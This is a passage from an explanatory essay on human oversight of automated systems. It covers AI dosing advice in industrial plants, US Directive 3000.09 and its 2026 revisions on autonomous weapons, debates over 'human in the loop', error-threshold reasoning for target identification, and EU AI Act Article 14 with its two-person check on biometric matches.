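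Drift is a harder problem for her, because it may never produce an unusual recommendation. Suppose a sensor ages and reads 1% lower each week. The AI responds by recommending slightly more chlorine each time, and each recommendation looks reasonable next to the previous one. After 20 weeks, the readings are almost a fifth too low. A weekly laboratory sample would reveal the error because it does not depend on the sensor. The plant should also retest the AI after a change of season, water source or equipment, before relying on it again.

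Whether a human should act as a safeguard at all depends on how much time there is to correct an error. An operator who checks hourly can still correct a bad dose if the water takes six hours to reach the first customer. She can't react in time if the pressure in a boiler can reach a dangerous level in seconds, so the safeguard there should be a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself, rather than a person or an AI. British nuclear inspectors take this approach to faults that develop in under about 30 minutes.

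A plant that has gathered enough evidence could let the AI adjust the dose itself within a range such as 1.9 to 2.1. The plant should keep the separate safety device however well the AI performs, because a year of good doses is little evidence about the rare failure the device is meant to stop.

### The US rule on human judgment in weapons

Military rules have to cover decisions that have extremely severe consequences and must be made very quickly. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears 18 kilometres away arrives in a minute. If twelve arrive together, an operator who had to approve each shot would have five seconds per missile.

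The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

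The directive instead defines weapons by what the human does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* relates the directive's categories to the more familiar terms.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Choose the target before the weapon engages it | In the loop |
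| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, after activation | Watch and override | On the loop |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, after activation | Set the limits beforehand | Out of the loop |

A weapon that selects its own targets normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use in the field. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. This exemption applies only when the targets are objects such as missiles, not people.

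A ship's defence system shows how this can work in practice:

1. Before deployment, engineers test the system, and specialists define what it may treat as an incoming missile by speed, height and direction.
2. The captain checks for civilian aircraft and activates the system for one sector of the sky and a limited period, such as 30 minutes.
3. The system fires at objects that fit the definition, while an operator watches and can stop it.
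4. If it can't stay within the limits of time and place, it ends the engagement or asks for further instructions, as the directive requires.
5. Afterwards, the crew reviews every engagement, including the ones that went well.

Most of the human judgment happens in the first two steps, since the operator in step 3 can rarely prevent the first mistaken shot.

This rule was under revision in 2026. In January, the Pentagon issued a memo on adopting AI faster. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the memo had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. The directive evidently survived, because on 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a new version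 has replaced it.

Yearly reviews make sense when the technology changes this fast, but they also give officials a chance each year to weaken the rule. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened its testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. A Senate committee approved its own provisions on the subject the same month, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

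Putting the rule into law would make it harder for the Pentagon to change, though the wording could still allow broad exceptions. The U.S. Senate's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require that operators be able to supervise weapons, intervene, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system. But these duties would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can interrupt, then argue that interruption was not appropriate to the design.

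### Whether "the loop" is still a useful idea

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, quotes the UK Ministry of Defence as seeking meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". This position does not define control by whether a person is in the loop. Depending on the weapon and the situation, someone can supervise it in real time, or people can control it by setting limits on where, when and against what it may operate. The amount of involvement can differ between a ship's missile defence and a drone searching a town, even if both run similar software.

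Critics of "the loop" want to drop the term because it draws attention to the last moment before a strike, when there may be little left to decide. If software has chosen the target, ranked it and presented it as urgent, a person who presses "approve" is in the loop but may have added nothing. The term also leaves out people who shaped the result earlier, such as those who chose the test conditions or defined what counts as a target.

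The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that "human on the loop" oversight fails in realistic operations, because automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experiments with coding agents support part of this, since people approved most dangerous commands even without an enemy or a deadline. Those experiments don't show how trained military operators would perform. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

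The problem grows when one program directs many weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and assigns weapons to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do this without a human. Otherwise, reviewers might examine each drone carefully and overlook the program that chooses their targets. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, and that both sides want software to reduce this number. If a program proposed 60 targets an hour and properly checking each one took ten minutes, an army would need ten people checking continuously.

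Bondar and Mande want the US to experiment with autonomy sooner, while Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses its dangers. Both conclude that the person at the end of the process may not be the one who makes the decision.

Unlike "context-appropriate", however, the old terms make clear whether a strike can happen without someone's consent. A ministry can call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context. The Cove reports that 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that phrase needs the same clarification. A useful rule has to name who decides, what information they have, how much time they have, and what they can still change.

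### Setting the error trade-off in advance or judging on the spot

Any system that identifies targets can attack something harmless or let a real attacker through. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so someone has to choose the balance.

People can make this choice in advance. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, F the harm from attacking a harmless object, and M the harm from missing a hostile one. Attacking does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

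p > F / (F + M).

If attacking a harmless object is nine times as bad as missing a hostile one, the system should fire only when p, the probability that the object is hostile, is above 90%. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Fixing the threshold beforehand lets commanders, lawyers and engineers discuss it when they are not under fire, test it on thousands of recorded cases and apply it consistently. An investigator can later see what they chose. There may also be no alternative when a decision is needed within seconds or the enemy has jammed the link to the operator. People who use the formula must state how much risk to bystanders they are accepting, although using it doesn't make an attack lawful.

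Its weakness is that p depends on how common hostile objects are where the system operates. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test where half of the objects are hostile, an alarm is right 99% of the time. In a place where only 100 of 100,000 objects are hostile, the detector flags 99 hostile objects and 999 harmless ones, so an alarm is right only about 9% of the time. A threshold chosen from the test results would lead the system to attack about ten harmless objects there for every hostile one.

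In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for judgment on the spot. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos argues that a machine should still not make such decisions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier can judge which from the surroundings and people's behaviour. The enemy also tries to look harmless. Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't give a machine this judgement, though he accepts that AI could have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources.

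His own story is awkward evidence for this, since it describes a skilled human with good information making a serious mistake, though it does not show that a machine would have done better. He does not compare error rates, and his claim about what AI will never be able to do is much harder to support than his claim that ground combat is ambiguous. A stronger reason for keeping a human there is that nobody can test a system on a representative sample of situations when the enemy adapts to defeat it.

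Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few bystanders and objects are easier to tell apart. A navy could therefore settle the trade-off in advance for missiles at sea, and tell crews to switch the system off near busy air routes. For soldiers in a town, the better rule is to have a person decide on each attack and let the software warn against an attack but never start one.

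### EU law: Article 14 and the two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess people's right to public benefits or identify people from a distance, and some safety parts of regulated products. The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

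Oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The company that provides the system has to build in the necessary measures where feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
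- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 sets no formula for combining risk, autonomy and context. That lets one law cover both exam marking and electricity networks, but two companies could reach different conclusions about similar systems. The duty also concerns what overseers can do rather than how often they catch errors. A recruiter who has taken a course on automation bias may still accept every ranking. To find out whether its oversight works, an employer has to test the recruiter with rankings that contain known mistakes.

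The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply when a system only checks that someone is who they say they are, as when a person unlocks a phone. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

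A procedure for a stadium's security team could be:

1. The system finds a possible match and shows both photographs, without a confidence score.
2. Two trained officers, who cannot see each other's answers, each record whether it is the same person.
3. If either says no or is unsure, nobody acts on the match.
4. If both say yes, an officer approaches the person and checks their identity before doing anything else.
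5. The software logs both decisions, and a supervisor regularly tests the officers with known false matches.

Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 faces a day and produce a false match for one in 5,000, or ten a day. An officer who catches 80% of them lets two through. If two officers make independent errors, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both, or about two every five days. But both officers may misjudge a blurred photograph of two similar people, in which case the second check adds little. If each officer also wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine matches, again independently, the pair confirms only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. The law accepts these extra missed matches so that fewer people are stopped by mistake.

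None of these duties had taken effect by December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, although stricter rules apply to those that public authorities use.

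### Where the settings agree and where they differ

| Setting | Criterion that dominates | Resulting rule | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Reversibility, under time pressure | Contain the threat at once, ask before doing anything permanent | The laptop stays disconnected |
| Industrial control | Severity | AI advises, a human and a separate safety system control | The plant keeps its last safe setting |
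| Missile defence | Time | Humans set the limits, the system acts within them | The system fires within those limits |
| Ground combat | Ambiguity and severity | A person decides on each attack | No attack |
| Remote identification in EU law | Severity for the person identified | Two people confirm separately | Nobody acts on the match |

In every row, people decide beforehand what the system may do alone, and the system cannot extend that permission itself. Utah's prescription trial and Singapore's framework also work this way.

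The largest practical difference is in the last column. A cautious default is easy to choose when doing nothing is safe, as with a face match. For a ship under attack, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, so its crew has to exercise judgment before the attack starts. An organisation should therefore check what happens in its own setting when no reviewer is available before it copies a rule from another setting.

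The rules also differ in how binding they are. Companies can ignore the cyber and industrial guidance. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The AI Act will be enforceable with fines, and it is the only one of the three written mainly to protect people outside the organisation. A company that risks losing its own data has a reason to pay for good oversight even if no law requires it, but a passer-by whom a camera mistakes for a criminal has no influence over how carefully officers check the match.
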